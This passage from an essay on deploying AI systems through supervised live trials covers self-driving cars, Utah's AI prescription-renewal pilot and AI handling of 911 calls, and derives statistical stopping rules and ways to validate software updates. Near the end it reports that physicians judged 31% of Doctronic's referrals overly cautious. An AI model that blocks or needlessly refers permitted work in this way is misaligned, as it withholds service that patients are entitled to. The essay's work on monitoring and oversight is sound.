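Brad Templeton argues in *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* that regulators don't need advance proof that self-driving cars are better than people. Regulators license teenagers after a basic test, knowing that new drivers are more dangerous than experienced ones, and take the licence away if a teenager's record is bad enough. Self-driving cars could start the same way after simulation and supervised driving. If their accident rate looked too high, the company would restrict where they drive or put safety drivers back until it fixed the problem.

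The arithmetic partly supports him, because a very bad system can be detected much sooner than a good one can be shown to be safe. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have its first fatal crash after about 9 million miles on average, a thirtieth of the 275 million fatality-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. But detecting the danger this way requires someone to die. The comparison with teenagers is also imperfect, because one bad driver has one car, while every car in a fleet may share the same fault.

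The strongest objection to learning from live use is that the company gains from the trial while people who never agreed to it carry part of the risk. The pedestrian in San Francisco, for example, was not Cruise's customer. In Utah, patients at least know they are using AI, consent to the program and can ask for a physician. Even so, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) protested that it had learned of the agreement late and called for the pilot's suspension. Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that each such agreement was a "controlled test". This answers the objection only for the first phase, and Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, objected to what follows, when review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

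Someone who calls 911 can't choose another service or wait for the next version of the AI. A trial is easier to justify, even for callers who would otherwise wait longest, if the centre has decided in advance when to stop it.

### A rule for stopping

Chance makes it impossible to guarantee that a vehicle at the safety goal would never be pulled, although Templeton writes that it never would be. If one failure in 10,000 calls is tolerable, a system that exactly meets that standard has a 50% chance of failing at least once within about 7,000 calls, so stopping at the first failure would be too strict.

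A centre could instead wait for 10,000 calls and stop if there had been three or more failures, or four or more.

| True failures per 10,000 calls | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tolerable) | 8% | 2% |
| 3 | 58% | 35% |
| 5 | 88% | 73% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 99% |

With a limit of four, the rule wrongly stops a tolerable system 2% of the time, but it fails to stop about a quarter of systems that pose five times the tolerable risk.

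These percentages apply to a single check. If the centre takes 10,000 calls every week and applies the rule each week, a tolerable system gets 52 chances a year to be unlucky. The probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.019)^52 ≈ 63%.

With a limit of three failures, it is about 99%. After a few such alarms, managers would probably start explaining them away, and might do the same with a real one.

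A *sequential test* allows for repeated checking. The centre picks a failure rate it would be alarmed by, here 5 in 10,000, and keeps a running likelihood ratio of that rate against the tolerable one. After k failures in n calls the ratio is approximately

5^k × e^(−4n/10,000).

Each failure multiplies the ratio by five, and each call without one lowers it slightly. The centre stops the system when the ratio reaches 20. If the system fails at the tolerable rate, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long he plays. So the chance of ever stopping a tolerable system is at most 5%, even if the centre checks after every call.

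In practice the rule is a short table, with the limits rounded down:

| Stop at this failure | if it comes within the first |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 550 calls |
| 3rd | 4,500 calls |
| 4th | 8,600 calls |
| 5th | 12,600 calls |
| 6th | 16,600 calls |

Each further failure adds about 4,000 calls. Checking continuously means the centre needs slightly stronger evidence to stop at any given moment. After exactly 10,000 calls, for example, it needs five failures instead of four.

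A system with 5 failures in 10,000 calls would run for about 9,000 calls on average before the rule stopped it, and would have failed four or five callers by then. Before the trial starts, the centre should be willing to state publicly that a system this bad could fail that many callers. A system only twice as bad as the tolerable rate has less than an even chance of ever being stopped. Catching it would take a test designed to detect a smaller difference, which would need more calls.

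Under-reporting does even more damage. If half of the failures go unreported, a system with 5 failures in 10,000 calls appears to have 2.5, which is almost exactly the rate at which this test loses its power to detect a problem. The test would then take more than a million calls on average to stop the system. The centre can correct for this by halving both rates in the test, but only if it has some idea of how many failures it misses.

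A counting rule also shouldn't be the only rule for stopping. If software tells a caller with chest pain to look up a clinic, the centre should pause that function at once and find out why. If replaying the call with small changes gives the same answer every time, the fault will affect every similar caller, so the centre shouldn't wait for a third error. The pause can be limited to certain calls or hours, as Templeton suggests keeping cars off certain roads so that passengers aren't stranded.

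### When earlier exposure still counts

Fixing the fault creates a new version of the system, but the existing record describes the old one. A month after the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to ABC7 News' *NHTSA* (2024). Templeton expects each version to be replaced before it has driven enough miles to show that it is safe. He thinks testing the previous version still matters, because successive versions are very similar.

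In Zhao and colleagues' road-testing example, the old version's record counts in full only if the assessor is sure that the new version is no worse, so similarity alone is not enough. Bishop and colleagues warn that even repairs to a machine-learning system may not help, and that its failure rate may rise and fall from one version to the next.

One way to check is to run both versions on the same calls, with the new one silent, and have people examine every call on which they disagree. The new version can fail only where the old one also failed or where the new one alone is wrong, so

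new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of calls on which only the new version fails.

If the old version handled 30,000 emergencies without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Suppose the two versions then run side by side on another 30,000 emergencies, and reviewers find none on which only the new one fails. The upper bound on the rate of such failures is also 1 in 10,000, and adding the two gives a bound of about 2 in 10,000 for the new version. For strict 95% confidence in the sum, each part needs a slightly higher bound. The comparison takes as many emergencies as the original record, but it puts no caller at risk, and many of the calls can come from the archive. Reviewers only have to judge the cases where the versions disagree, which may be a few dozen.

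This works for software that sorts calls or raises alerts, but less well for software that asks its own questions. It also doesn't help if the callers have changed along with the software, for example when a county releases an update and adds a new language in the same week. Changing one thing at a time keeps more of the old evidence usable.

Updates meant to make the system less cautious need the most new evidence. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found some of its referrals overly cautious. The system referred 28% of requests, and physicians found 31% of those referrals overly cautious, which is about 9% of all requests. They agreed with the other referrals, which make up 19% of requests, and a looser version might start approving some of those too. The existing agreement rates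 don't cover such approvals, because the current version doesn't make them.

Utah's phases are based on the number of patients, regardless of which version of the software they use. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned that after a system is adopted, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received. A simple safeguard would be to return the affected cases to full review after any change that lets the software approve something it used to pass to a person.
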